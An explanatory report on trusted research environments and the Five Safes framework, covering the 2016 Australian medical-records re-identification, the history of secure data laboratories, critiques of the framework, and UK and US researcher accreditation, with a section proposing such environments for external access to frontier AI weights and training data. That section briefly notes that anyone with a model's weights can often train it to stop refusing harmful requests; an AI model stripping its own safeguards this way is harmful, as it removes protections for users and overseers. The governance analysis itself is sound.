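# Trusted research environments and the Five Safes as a model for controlled access to frontier AI

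## Why confidential data is studied in controlled environments

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a controlled computing system in which approved researchers analyse confidential data without taking it away. Statistical agencies, health services and universities run such systems under various names; the UK Data Service's *Celebrating 10 years of secure remote access in the UK* lists research data centre, secure enclave and secure data environment among them. The data holder decides who may use the data, and its staff check results before they leave the environment. Many data holders group these controls under the Five Safes: projects, people, settings, data and outputs. The UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) developed this framework in 2003, according to Felix Ritchie's *The ‘Five Safes’*.

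Controlled environments are needed because some research requires microdata, which are records about individual people, households or firms rather than totals and averages. A national total can show how many people took a drug. To learn whether those people later went into hospital more often than similar people who did not take it, a researcher has to follow each patient through the records. Data holders can first remove names, addresses and other direct identifiers, which leaves de-identified data, but the details that make the records useful can also reveal whom they describe. Working out who a record describes, usually by matching it with other information, is called re-identification.

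### The Australian release of 2016

In August 2016 the Australian Department of Health published the medical and pharmaceutical billing records of a tenth of the population. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) puts the number of people at about 2.9 million, while the national privacy regulator's *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (OAIC, 2018) puts it at about 2.5 million. The medical records ran from 1984 to 2014 and the prescription records from 2003. Anyone could download the file without registering (*Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, 2019).

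As precautions, the department had encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, given a year of birth instead of a full date, merged the states and territories into four regions, and removed very rare items and patients over 100. It had also moved every date by up to 14 days. The OAIC notes that each patient's dates all moved by the same amount, so the intervals between that patient's treatments did not change.

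The encryption protecting the doctors failed first. The department had published a description of its method, and the three researchers, computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, could guess the algorithm from it and reverse it. They told the government in September, and the department withdrew the file the same day. By then people had downloaded it about 1,500 times, and withdrawing the file did not remove those copies.

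Standard encryption would have fixed that flaw but would not have protected the patients. Culnane and colleagues matched the unencrypted parts of the records with facts available elsewhere, without decrypting the patients' numbers. Teague first looked for herself. The file held 17,310 women with her year of birth. Adding the years in which two of her children were born cut that to 59, and her home state cut it to 23. None of those 23 matched the children's exact birthdays, allowing for the shifted dates. She was not in the sample, but if she had been, a few facts of the kind found in a short biography would have identified her.

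She was one of more than 55,000 mothers in the file whose combination of birth year and childbirth dates matched no other record. Even if the dates had been blurred more, with shifts of up to 90 days, over 9,000 mothers would still have been unique, and errors that large would spoil many studies of pregnancy. An attacker could also look up many people at once. Of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a yearly total of Medicare benefits that nobody else in the file shared, and a health insurer could compare these totals with its own accounts.

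The team then searched for people whose lives are partly public. They took childbirth dates from Wikipedia and news stories, footballers' injuries and surgeries from sports coverage, and dates of politicians' operations from news reports. Their 43 queries produced seven unique matches, and they thought three or four of these were probably right. They could not be sure because the file leaves out 90% of people, so a record that matches a famous person might belong to someone else, with the famous person missing from the file. One promising match, on a senator's tuberculosis test, did not hold up when national billing counts showed four such tests for men of about his age in his state at that time.

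These numbers are small, and the regulator gave them limited weight. The OAIC found that the department had breached privacy law over the doctors. But it held that patients were not "reasonably identifiable", because finding any given patient would take so much work and was so unlikely to succeed, although it accepted that a few re-identifications had probably occurred. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* disputes that conclusion, citing the patients whom the Melbourne team had matched with confidence. Part of the disagreement is about whose risk to measure. The regulator considered the risk that a stranger would identify a typical patient. The risk is much greater for a patient whose former partner, colleague or insurer already knows a few dates and has a reason to look.

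The two sides had similar views on what to do next. The regulator doubted that anyone could de-identify such a detailed file well enough for full public release while keeping it useful, and advised data holders to consider releasing such records only to trusted recipients. Culnane and colleagues suggested secure, controlled access for researchers, with mathematical privacy protection for any statistics made public. The department restricted later releases to approved research organisations.

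### Three ways to give access

A data holder that wants outsiders to use its records can publish a file, send out copies under licence, or let researchers work inside a TRE.

When a data holder releases a public file, it can protect people only by altering the data before publication. It does not know who the users are and cannot recall the file if someone later finds a weakness. Altering the data works well enough for totals and coarse samples. With rich records, the data holder has to choose between detail and safety, as the Australian department discovered.

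A licensed download adds a check on the recipient. The data holder approves an applicant, agrees terms and sends them a copy to analyse on their own computer. Australia began doing something like this in 2005, supplying a sample of prescription records to approved research organisations for a fee. According to the OAIC, the department based its 2016 encryption on the approach used for that file. The approach had gone more than a decade without a public failure, but it failed after about a month on the open web, which suggests that much of the earlier safety came from limiting who received the data.

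Once a data holder releases data under a licence, it can no longer see how the data is used. It can punish misuse that is discovered, but it has no technical means of preventing it. Each new recipient also means another copy to guard. *Better, Broader, Safer* (Goldacre and Morley, 2022), a government-commissioned review of English health data, adds that officials who must approve every such release on trust become anxious and slow, and that many projects are abandoned while awaiting approval.

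In a TRE, researchers analyse data on a computer that the data holder controls. Because the holder controls the computer as well as the contract, it can leave more detail in the records. *Secure access to confidential microdata* (Ritchie, 2008) describes the graded system that ONS used in the 2000s. ONS deposited anonymised social surveys in a national archive, released more detailed versions to limited groups under a special licence, and kept business records for a secure laboratory. Business records are poorly suited to the first two routes. If a region has one large steelworks, for example, blurring the figures enough to hide it removes most of what an economist would want to know about steel in that region. The drawback of a secure laboratory is that it takes time and money from both the researcher and the data holder.

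Suppose an economist wants to know whether firms that train more apprentices go on to pay higher wages, and she applies to a laboratory modelled on the ONS one. Her application sets out the question, the surveys she needs and why the work serves a valid statistical purpose. Once staff approve it, she takes a compulsory course on handling confidential data. She then logs in at a terminal that displays her work, while the records and the computing stay on the laboratory's servers. She has no email or internet connection there, so she cannot send data to a colleague. She links a survey of earnings to a survey of workplaces, fits her statistical models and draws up some tables. One table includes a group of only two firms, and either could subtract its own wage bill from the total to learn the other's, so she merges that group with a larger one. She asks for the results, and a member of staff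 checks them and releases them for discussion with her co-authors. When the paper is ready, she submits its tables again, and staff apply a stricter test before she may publish them.

### From research data centres to health records

The earliest facility considered here is the US Census Bureau's headquarters centre, which the US Census Bureau (2022) dates to 1982. According to the US Census Bureau's *Boston* page, the first remote centre opened in the bureau's Boston office in 1994 and moved in 2002 to the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation. Centres opened at Berkeley and Los Angeles in 1998, and later at other universities and at regional branches of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Local groups of research institutions typically pay to maintain the centres.

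Canada took up the idea after a 1998 study of the difficulties facing its social scientists. According to Statistics Canada's *About the access*, a national task force recommended research facilities where academics could use detailed government files. The Canadian Research Data Centre Network dates its start to 2000. Canada also took the unusual step of making researchers "deemed employees" of Statistics Canada. Under the rules in the agency's *Research Data Centres*, they must first obtain a security clearance, complete training and swear an oath of secrecy.

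ONS opened its Virtual Microdata Laboratory in January 2004, with ten academic users in four research groups. Earlier centres had mostly relied on guarded rooms, but ONS put much of the security into software, using the central servers and bare terminals described in the apprenticeship example. Denmark was the only other European country using this method at the time. By early 2008, ONS had trained about 400 researchers and had 89 live projects. Ritchie, in *Access to business microdata in the UK*, reports a ten-fold rise in outside researchers' use of ONS business data. Some of that rise may reflect data that ONS had newly organised for research, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that strict controls drive researchers away.

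Researchers still had to travel to an ONS office. In 2011, a separate service for universities began offering secure remote access, so many academics no longer had to make the trip (Woollard, 2022, *Marking 10 years of UKDS SecureLab*). The ONS laboratory's successor now has over 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of whom are working on some 800 live projects (ADR UK, 2025, *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*).

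Health data in England moved into controlled environments more slowly. For years the National Health Service (NHS) removed direct identifiers from records, sent out extracts and bound the recipients by contract. It twice planned to collect family doctors' records from across the country and distribute them this way, first in the care.data programme of 2013 and again in 2021. Both plans met wide opposition over privacy. By the end of 2021 about three million patients had opted out of sharing their records beyond their own practice, enough to make the data less useful for research. The NHS rescued the second plan by promising that researchers would see the national records only inside a TRE.

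The Goldacre Review (Goldacre and Morley, April 2022) urged the NHS to make trusted research environments (TREs) the normal place to analyse patient records wherever there was a privacy risk. It argued against sending out copies of records because patients can be identified from everyday knowledge. Someone at the school gate may know roughly how old a mother is, where she lives and when she had her children, which is often enough to find her record. The review proposed no more than three national TREs and told the NHS to close the existing bulk flows of family doctors' records once TREs could meet users' needs. It made an exception for patients who had agreed to have their data sent elsewhere. It also predicted that research would speed up, because officials could approve projects faster if they no longer had to trust each recipient with a copy.

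The Department of Health and Social Care's *Data access policy update* (2023) made secure data environments the intended default for research on NHS data. It kept exceptions for legal reasons, for studies whose participants had consented to sharing, and for work beyond the environments' technical capacity. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) describes directions of February 2026 that narrowed the exception for consented studies. A study that receives its participants' family-doctor records under these directions may share them with outside researchers only through a secure data environment.

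### The same problem in AI research

Outsiders who want to study artificial intelligence also lack access to the most informative material. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its weights are the numbers learned in training, and its training data is the text, images and other material from which it learned them. Most external researchers, meaning those the developer does not employ, have only black-box access, which lets them send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access extends to the model's internal workings, including the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes as it handles an input) and the gradients (which indicate how a small change to each weight would alter the result). A researcher with only black-box access can record that a model gave dangerous advice, but cannot trace the computation that produced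 it. The researcher also often cannot tell whether a model solved a test problem or the answer was in its training data, or whether the developer changed the model between experiments.

Developers of closed models have reasons to refuse researchers more access. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and can often train it to stop refusing harmful requests. A rival could use a copy without paying for the model's development. The training data may contain personal information and copyrighted work, and disclosing it could harm the people described and lead to lawsuits. As with the Australian file, nobody can recall the copies. A TRE might let researchers examine this material without handing it over. How far an arrangement built for confidential records can serve that purpose depends partly on how well existing environments have worked, including at UK Biobank,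 a large British health study whose controls failed in April 2026. It also depends on two differences between statistical agencies and AI developers. An agency protects the people in its records, whereas a developer must also protect the model itself. And ONS is not the subject of the research when an economist uses its data to study wages, while a developer would be deciding who may investigate its own product.

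## The Five Safes framework and the dispute over what it guarantees

The Five Safes breaks a decision about confidential data into five questions. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton (2016), in *Five Safes*, word them roughly like this:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: can the data holder trust the researchers to use it appropriately?
- Safe settings: does the place or system where they work limit unauthorised use?
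- Safe data: how much risk of disclosure is there in the records themselves?
- Safe outputs: could the results reveal anything confidential?

Under projects, a data holder considers whether the research is lawful and ethical, who benefits from it, and what happens to the data afterwards. Under people, the holder considers users' technical skill as well as their honesty, because a user who doesn't understand the training may break a rule without noticing. Under settings, the holder considers how it stores the records and whether its systems would catch an authorised user's mistake. Under data, it checks that the records contain enough detail for the project and no more than it needs. Outputs covers whatever leaves the environment, such as a table in which one unusual person stands out.

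The word "safe" has misled many readers, because data under the heading "safe data" can still carry risk. Desai and colleagues describe safety as "a measure, not a state". A data holder chooses a level under each heading, such as how safe the data are or how trusted the users are.

### Controls that make up for one another

The framework's central claim is that a data holder should judge the five levels together. Strong limits on people and settings can then justify giving researchers more sensitive data.

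A tax authority that wants outsiders to study income tax returns could publish a file on its website. It would then give up control over projects, people, settings and later outputs, so it could protect taxpayers only by changing the data. It might release a small sample, replace exact incomes with bands, group the highest earners together and name only the region where each person lives. A researcher could use that file to describe the national spread of incomes, but not to study the highest earners in one town.

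Now suppose the authority links the same returns to school records so that an economist can study how exam results relate to earnings at thirty. Linking makes each record more revealing, since a school, a birth year and a run of exact incomes could single out many people. The authority removes only names and tax numbers, but compensates with strict controls under the other four headings, much like those in the apprenticeship example. Staff review the economist's application, train her, restrict her to an isolated system and check her tables before release.

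Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, compare the controls that a data holder might apply to three versions of a single dataset:

| Form of access | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public file | None | None | None | None | Very high: full anonymisation |
| Licensed download | Some: online application | Some: licence | Some: online guidance | None | High: for example, little geographical detail |
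| Secure environment | High: staff review the application | High: compulsory training | High: isolated system | High: staff review every output | Minimal: direct identifiers removed |

Bailie and Gong (2025) fill in the same grid differently in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*. They attribute a public file's protection to control over outputs and rate control over its data as low, reasoning that the file goes straight to the general public, as a researcher's published results do. The same file can therefore be rated in two ways, so two data holders with identical arrangements could give themselves different ratings.

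A data holder judges the levels together but can plan them separately. Suppose a committee has to decide whether researchers may use the linked tax records to study schooling. It should answer yes or no on the assumption that suitable computers, training and checks can be provided. Desai and colleagues reject making the answer depend on how secure the computers are, because the quality of a computer system has no bearing on whether the purpose is right. Someone must later test the assumption. If no secure system exists, the proposal fails, but the purpose is still good and the committee need not debate it again. This also keeps meetings under control, since in Ritchie's experience statisticians, computer specialists and data collectors each try to settle their own part of the problem first.

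Ritchie also sorts the headings into two groups. Projects, people and settings are managerial controls, which govern who uses the data, why and where. Data and outputs are statistical controls, which limit what the numbers can reveal. He recommends settling the managerial controls first, then choosing a level of detail in the data that the other arrangements make acceptable. The tax authority would therefore decide on the economist, her training and the system before considering whether to blur any incomes. Older practice started with the data, because the law depended on whether it was identifiable. Data holders therefore concentrated on anonymising it, often at the expense of the research.

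Cost, however, can favour publishing an anonymised file over running a secure environment. Desai and colleagues point out that anonymising a public file takes a large initial investment, but each additional user then costs almost nothing. A secure environment has ongoing costs for reviewing applications, training users and checking results. A data holder with thousands of potential users and little money may reasonably publish a less detailed file, even though a secure environment would support better research.

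### From a laboratory's security model to legislation

Ritchie conceived the framework in 2002 for the ONS laboratory. The proposal sent to the ONS board at the start of 2003 had four headings: projects, people, settings and outputs. It did not need a heading for data because the laboratory held only detailed records. American and British academic groups adopted this version from 2005. ONS added a heading for safe data in about 2007 to describe its public files in the same terms.

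People first called the Five Safes the "VML security model", after the Virtual Microdata Laboratory. The present name came from New Zealand, and Desai and colleagues trace it to a 2013 web search for "felix ritchie Five Safes". By then some organisations were reading "safe" literally and treating a low level of safety under any heading as a failure. The 2016 paper, the first detailed account of the framework, tried to correct this reading.

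The framework spread quickly after that. Green and Ritchie count 2 academic references to it in 2014 and 96 in 2022. By 2023, every general-purpose research data centre run by UK government bodies and universities for health and social science used it to describe its arrangements, as did the statistical offices of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway. Adopting the headings did not always change how a centre operated. The French secure data centre, for example, applied them to its existing rules to make comparison with other countries easier.

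In the UK, the law followed practice. When Ritchie devised the model, access to ONS business data depended on a 1947 Act written only with the production of totals in mind, and admitting researchers took lengthy legal negotiation. A 2007 Act introduced the status of "approved researcher". The Digital Economy Act 2017 then set up accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs, overseen by the UK Statistics Authority. The 2017 Act has no separate accreditation for data, which Green and Ritchie describe as effectively the residual.

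Australia wrote the headings into law more directly. A South Australian Act of 2016 requires data-sharing agreements to follow all five. The Australian Bureau of Statistics adopted the framework after a critical audit in 2014. In 2017 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended it for the whole federal government. Parliament passed the Data Availability and Transparency Act in 2022, which calls the headings "data sharing principles". *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management*, a 2020 working paper by Ritchie and Green, explains that the government dropped the word "safe" partly because non-specialists kept misunderstanding it.

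Agencies have made little use of the federal Act. iTnews' *Government data sharing law falls flat* reports that an official review found agencies had registered eight agreements and, by mid-2024, created one dataset, on disability. These figures measure how much data agencies shared, so they are not evidence about how well the principles protect it. The review reached Parliament in March 2026 with 15 recommendations. According to the law firm Holding Redlich's *The future of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* (2026), the reviewer wanted to keep the Act but amend it significantly. The Act will expire on 1 April 2027 unless it is extended, and the Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* describes the government as still considering its response.

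### The Culnane critique and the replies

The most thorough attack on the framework appeared while the Australian government was consulting on a draft of the federal Act. Chris Culnane and Benjamin Rubinstein, who had helped expose the flaws in the 2016 release of Australian medical records, wrote a short paper with David Watts arguing that the Five Safes was the wrong basis for such a law (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020, *Not fit for Purpose*).

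Green and Ritchie reply to the critics by name in a single sentence. They accuse the critics of attacking a straw man by treating "safe" as an absolute standard and then showing that no such standard is possible. Readers have to infer Green and Ritchie's answers to the other objections from their general defence of the framework.

The charge that Culnane and colleagues attack a straw man is only partly fair. They argue that perfect safety would mean admitting nobody or deleting the data, but they also accept that any real arrangement falls somewhere on a scale of safety. They object that nobody has defined the points on that scale, so an organisation can adopt the Five Safes and declare its data safe even when anyone could re-identify the people in it.

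Green and Ritchie defend the framework's lack of measurements, arguing that no common unit exists for comparing the value of a project with the strength of a computer system. Even the risk of re-identification, the easiest part to calculate, depends on guesses about what an attacker knows, wants and can afford. Software may report that risk to many decimal places, but it is still based on guesses, and people tend to trust a number more than a verbal judgement whether or not the number is more reliable.

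This is a good argument against a safety score, but a minimum standard does not need a score. Green and Ritchie describe a proposal by Boniface and colleagues for "red lines", one of which would allow unrestricted release only for fully anonymised data. A data holder would still need to judge what counts as full anonymisation, but it could not excuse weak anonymisation by citing good intentions. The Five Safes contains no such lines. Green and Ritchie call it "an empty structure, by design", and regard one government organisation's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" as meaningless. They blame bad results on those who implement the framework. The objection that the framework sets no minimum therefore stands, and its defenders largely accept that it sets none but dispute that this is a flaw.

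Culnane and colleagues also complain that the framework does not rank strong technical measures above weaker ones. Their main example is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to put a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the distribution of those results. They contrast it with k-anonymity, an older method that makes each record share its identifying details with several others. Researchers have successfully attacked k-anonymity, but a data holder can list either method under safe data, and nothing in the framework identifies differential privacy as the stronger one.

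Green and Ritchie accept that differential privacy can solve the problem of risky outputs, but they say the right amount of noise depends on the other controls. A result seen only by trained researchers may need less noise than one on a public website. In a harsher earlier working paper, Ritchie and Green argued that the mathematical guarantee holds only in very limited circumstances, and that the method can produce nonsensical results outside a narrow use, mainly tables of counts with no rare events. Bailie and Gong fall between the two sides. They value the precision of differential privacy but note that it covers only parts of the data and outputs headings and cannot determine whether a project is legitimate.

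The objection is strong for published statistics, because a framework that treats a broken method and a proven one alike gives poor guidance to a data holder without its own experts. It is weaker for the economist with the linked tax records, because she needs to work with the exact data, and Culnane and colleagues themselves say that differential privacy typically protects aggregate results. She would still need a secure environment, whichever method protected the tables she published.

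Culnane and colleagues also argue that under the Five Safes, a data holder assesses the risk once and has no duty to reassess it, even though the risk can change. Data that nobody can re-identify today may become identifiable next year, when someone publishes another dataset to match it with. A trustworthy researcher may fall out with a former partner whose records are in the system. Culnane and colleagues point to cryptography, where specialists rate a key as strong enough against a certain kind of attacker until a certain date.

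Green and Ritchie come closest to answering this objection when they discuss the Australian Computer Society's proposal for a sixth heading, "safe lifecycle", which would cover matters such as archiving and changes in sensitivity over time. They think the existing headings can accommodate the idea, and they already teach data users to treat collection, processing and analysis as separate problems. That allows a data holder to reassess its risks but does not require it to, so this objection also remains unanswered. How much this matters depends on where the data is. If a new risk emerges, the tax authority can close the economist's account or remove a variable from the secure system the same day, but it can do nothing about copies of its public file.

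The legal objection is harder to judge because its strength varies by jurisdiction. Culnane and colleagues argue that privacy law already allows data sharing with consent or for a recognised public interest. In their view, the Five Safes adds a second set of vague tests, and people's rights suffer if officials use those tests in place of the law. Green and Ritchie respond to a similar concern when they reject a proposal for a separate "safe law" heading. They ask why "safe projects" does not already cover lawfulness, and point out that modern data protection laws, like the Five Safes, combine several kinds of control and avoid absolute standards.

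That answer works reasonably well in the UK, where an organisation using the framework must also obey data protection law and the 2017 Act makes a public body responsible for accreditation. It works badly in South Australia, which, when the critics wrote, had put the Five Safes into legislation but had no privacy statute for its public sector. People there depended on the framework for protection that a privacy law would provide elsewhere.

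The last part of the critique disputes the claim that controls can make up for one another. Supporters often compare the Five Safes to the graphic equaliser on a stereo, where the sound can still be good if one slider is turned down and another up. Culnane and colleagues compare them instead to a house of cards. If the data holder is wrong about a person, it may also be wrong about the project, because that person wrote the project description. The setting may fail as well, since someone working remotely can record the screen, and even in a guarded room a determined user can memorise a few facts.

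Green and Ritchie agree that the controls depend on one another. They criticise another author for assuming independence, and they give this interaction as a reason why no simple formula can trade one control against another. Training affects how well the computer controls work, and the computer system affects how likely a user is to make a mistake. This appears to conflict with the 2016 paper by Desai and colleagues, whose first precept is "dimensions are independent". The two positions are compatible if independence describes only the order of work. A committee can consider people and settings on different days, even though a weakness in one changes the risk in the other. The equaliser is a poor analogy for this, because moving one slider on a stereo does not move the others.

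The critics overstate their case when they imply that one failure can defeat all the controls. They admit that a remote environment greatly reduces the risk of losing a whole file, and that copying data from the screen takes effort and is risky for the thief. Whether one control makes up for another depends on what has gone wrong. In the tax example, an isolated system protects well against a careless economist, who cannot leave the records on a train, but much less well against a dishonest one with a camera. A data holder that relies on strong settings to offset weak vetting should therefore be able to name the kind of misconduct it expects those settings to stop.

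### Proposals to change the framework

The best-developed proposal, Ritchie and Tava's *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?* (2020), would put "safe projects" ahead of the other four headings. The paper describes a training exercise in which participants rank the headings by importance. Over the years people have made a good case for each of the five. The Australian consultation changed Ritchie and Tava's own view, because most of the public's worries were about purpose: who decides what is in the public interest, what stops an agency from reusing data for something else, and what happens to the data afterwards. They conclude that a data holder should settle these questions first, because there is no reason to design a secure system for a project whose likely benefits do not outweigh its costs and reasonable risks. The other four headings then cover how to carry out the project.

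On this view, a project with a bad purpose should be rejected however strong its security is. That would close a gap in the original scheme, where strong controls elsewhere might seem to compensate for a doubtful project. It would leave the reverse problem that Bailie and Gong observe, in which supporters of the framework let a project of great public value justify looser controls under other headings. A valuable purpose can make a risk worth taking, but it does not reduce the risk to the people in the records. Ritchie and Tava also concede that many of the costs and benefits cannot be measured, so the judgement of a project's purpose, which this view treats as the most important decision, would be among the hardest to check. Green and Ritchie report the argument for putting projects first but maintain that no heading has inherent precedence.

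The UK Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which sets standards for official statistics, has also suggested loosening the "safe projects" heading. In July 2023 it recommended that the UK Statistics Authority review the framework, because technology had changed and researchers were linking data in more complex ways. Ed Humpherson, its Director General for Regulation, later proposed replacing "safe projects" with "safe programmes". He gives the example of a researcher studying how wealth affects health, who may not know in advance which variables matter and has to apply again if she chooses the wrong ones. Approval for a programme would let her explore the wealth and health data within a broad area of research.

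Ritchie told Humpherson that the present system also encourages waste, because researchers who fear the delay of a second application ask for as much data as possible in the first. Other experts doubted that the word "programme" would achieve much, since what one group calls a programme another calls a project, and suggested that data holders publish the uses they will never approve. Better descriptions of the data, or artificial records with the same structure, would also help researchers to plan before they apply. Humpherson presented the change as a starting point for debate. Its drawback is that staff who approve a broad programme know less about what each user will do, so they must rely more on the people, the setting and the checks on results.

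Other authors want more headings. Besides "safe lifecycle", the Australian Computer Society has proposed safe organisations, outcomes, use and response, where "response" covers what a data holder does after an accident. Green and Ritchie object that outcomes, use, outputs and projects overlap too much to be considered separately, which defeats the purpose of dividing the problem. They are more sympathetic to "safe response". They think a competent organisation already plans for breaches when it designs its training and systems, but accept that a separate heading might force others to do so.

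### What an outsider learns when a data holder follows the Five Safes

If a data holder says it follows the Five Safes, an outsider can infer that its staff share a vocabulary and have probably considered more than anonymisation, but not how strict any of its controls are. The tax authority could say it follows the framework for both the file on its website and the linked records in its secure system. UK Biobank, whose controls failed in April 2026, also says it follows the framework.

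A claim to follow the Five Safes also does not show that anyone else has checked. Bailie and Gong describe the framework as a self-assessment, in which the organisation releasing the data rates its own arrangements but is not itself rated. Accreditation under the Digital Economy Act is more informative, because a separate public body oversees it and can be asked what it examined.

To learn more, an outsider would have to ask about particular controls: what a dishonest approved user could take away, who last tested the system, and what has changed since then. It would also help to know which projects the data holder has refused. Under safe projects, Desai and colleagues list research whose results are critical of the data owner as one of several difficult cases. They offer no rule for deciding these cases, which the framework leaves to the data owner.

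## How researchers and projects are approved

Before anyone can use a TRE that holds government data, officials must approve both the person and the project (the "safe people" and "safe projects" of the Five Safes). The UK and the United States both make these decisions separately, but in a different order and under different rules.

### Accreditation in the United Kingdom

The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share de-identified data with accredited researchers for accredited projects. It covers most government records, but not those that public bodies hold to provide health services or adult social care. The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation on new accreditation criteria, reports more than 6,400 accredited researchers, nearly 1,300 accredited projects and 12 accredited environments.

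The economist would begin with her own accreditation. ONS, which runs the process, asks for an undergraduate degree with a substantial proportion of mathematics or statistics, at lower second-class honours or above. Without one, she needs at least three years' experience of quantitative research. She then takes a free course on data security, personal responsibility, the Five Safes and statistical disclosure control, the methods for judging and reducing the risk that a statistic reveals something about an individual. After passing a test, she accepts a declaration committing her to protect the data. Her accreditation lasts five years, and she must pass the test again to renew it. The UK Statistics Authority publishes her name on a register, and she must give a reason if she wants to stay off it. Research Data Scotland's *Researcher approvals and training* puts the process at around three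 to five weeks.

Someone who does not yet qualify can apply for provisional accreditation, which lasts three years. A fully accredited researcher at the same organisation must oversee all of that person's projects and accept responsibility for any breach.

The economist's project needs its own approval. She applies through the TRE where she plans to work, and its staff send the application to the Research Accreditation Panel, which the UK Statistics Authority set up. Three panel members, at least one of them independent, consider it. The Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework* requires the research to be lawful, ethical, transparent and in the public interest. The data must suit the question, and everyone on the project must be accredited.

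The UK Statistics Authority is consulting until 23 October 2026 on the revised criteria, which spell out what counts as the public interest. A project's main purpose must be to inform public policy, public services or decisions that benefit people in the UK, to test or improve existing research and statistics, or to add significantly to knowledge of social and economic trends. The apprenticeship study would probably qualify, because its results could inform government policy on training. A recruitment company's study of what its rivals pay would not, because its main purpose would be private. The criteria also explicitly allow projects that challenge official statistics, such as a study intended to show that ONS has made a mistake.

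Some of the people who judge projects work for bodies that hold the data. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025) list 15 members present and describe six as independent. The others included officials from the tax authority, the Department for Work and Pensions, NHS England and the ONS.

A data holder can refuse to supply records even after the panel has accredited a project. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 15 May 2025* (2025) describe a study of incentives for business growth that came before the panel when HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, had not yet agreed to provide its data. Members thought the application needed more research questions and a clearer link to an earlier project by the same lead researcher. The Statistics Authority's head of legal and data services advised that the missing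 agreement need not block accreditation. The panel accredited the study as an exploratory project, limited to ONS data until the tax authority gave its approval.

Exploratory projects let researchers check whether the data can answer their question, but don't allow them to publish results. These projects partly address the problem Humpherson described, of researchers who cannot know in advance which variables matter. But by December 2025 ONS was proposing to withdraw them from its Secure Research Service, and the panel thought low demand suggested they were unnecessary. Members suggested that staff could instead give applicants tables of overall counts, to show whether a dataset was large enough. They were unsure whether some researchers doing exploratory work would then have no way to get data.

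The UK Statistics Authority publishes a list of the projects it accredits, but the list does not include applications that the panel rejected.

Health research in England has separate arrangements. The December minutes describe a plan to accredit NHS secure data environments under a lightly amended version of the 2017 Act's framework. The plan covers only the environments, so it would not extend the panel's approval of researchers and projects to NHS records.

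### Special Sworn Status in the United States

American statistical agencies used to run separate application systems. The Data Foundation's *One Front Door, Years in the Making* describes researchers facing "sixteen front doors", with different forms and rules at nearly every agency. Congress required a common process in 2018. The resulting portal opened in December 2022 with a catalogue of confidential datasets and a single application form for all 16 principal statistical agencies.

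In this system the project comes first. Suppose the economist wants to use Census Bureau surveys in one of the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDC), the network that grew out of the bureau's early centres. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, at least two subject experts review each proposal. Other staff check its legal basis, the risk that its results will disclose confidential information, and whether the data exist. The bureau allows itself up to 12 weeks to decide, but other organisations that supplied the data may need longer.

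A researcher must show the Census Bureau that publicly available data could not answer her question and that her purpose is statistical. The bureau prohibits commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody may use an individual census return as evidence in legal or administrative proceedings without the respondent's consent.

Her project must also benefit the Census Bureau in at least one of 13 recognised ways, such as by documenting errors in how a survey records apprentices. A study of great public value would fail if it offered the bureau nothing. The UK test has no such requirement. FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) tells researchers that the bureau swears them in to further its own agenda and that nobody has a right to appointment.

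Once the bureau approves her project, the economist can apply for Special Sworn Status, which makes her subject to the same penalties as a bureau employee if she discloses confidential information. She provides fingerprints and a notarised document, and completes online training. She then lists where she has lived, studied, worked and travelled, and gives references. The bureau does an initial review, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a federal body that investigates people's backgrounds, completes the process with an interview. The bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months. Because this wait begins only after the project is approved, she could easily wait six months in total to see her first record.

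Finally, she swears an oath of confidentiality that binds her for life. Breaking it is punishable by a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's affidavit. She has to renew her status and security training every year. The training covers how to handle federal tax records even if her project does not use them, because she might see some by accident in a shared laboratory.

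### What each check is meant to prevent

Project review is the main defence against unsuitable purposes. Reviewers can reject a plainly commercial study before anyone gets access to the data, and they can cut a request for 40 variables to the ten needed to answer the research question. But they rely on the applicant's description of the project. If the recruitment company presented its interest in rivals' pay as a study of regional wages, the panel might not discover the real purpose. A public register gives other people a chance to notice, but only after the project has been approved.

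Qualifications, training and tests address carelessness. An untrained user might not see why a table covering two firms is dangerous, or might mention an interesting case to a colleague. Passing the test shows that a researcher knew the rules that day, not that they will follow them a year later. ONS's guidance lists what its course covers but gives no evidence that the course affects conduct. The Five Safes website, which promotes the framework, says researchers can be careless or forgetful but also cites no study.

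The case for training in official guidance rests more on common sense than on measurement. The effect of training would be hard to isolate, because everyone in these environments has taken it, leaving no untrained group for comparison, and the computer system prevents many mistakes that a careless user would otherwise make. Comparing the American yearly refresher with the British five-year interval would not isolate the effect either, because the two systems also differ in their background checks and penalties. A data holder could learn more by checking its own records for how often researchers submit risky tables before and after a refresher course.

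The American system uses a background investigation to guard against deliberate misuse, while the ONS verification check confirms only qualifications or experience. ADR UK's *Data access* says that researchers in Northern Ireland also need a certificate from AccessNI, which checks criminal records.

Investigations take time and staff, and agencies do not always finish them promptly. In 2022 an inspector general found between 6,000 and 12,000 unfinished cases, some dating from 2014, at the four-person office that vets Census Bureau employees (Government Executive, 2022). These cases concerned people the bureau had hired, not outside researchers, but they show how people can start work before an agency has finished checking them. Even a completed investigation covers only a person's past and cannot predict who will later be short of money or fall out with an employer, so both countries also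 rely on the threat of punishment.

### Penalties on people and on institutions

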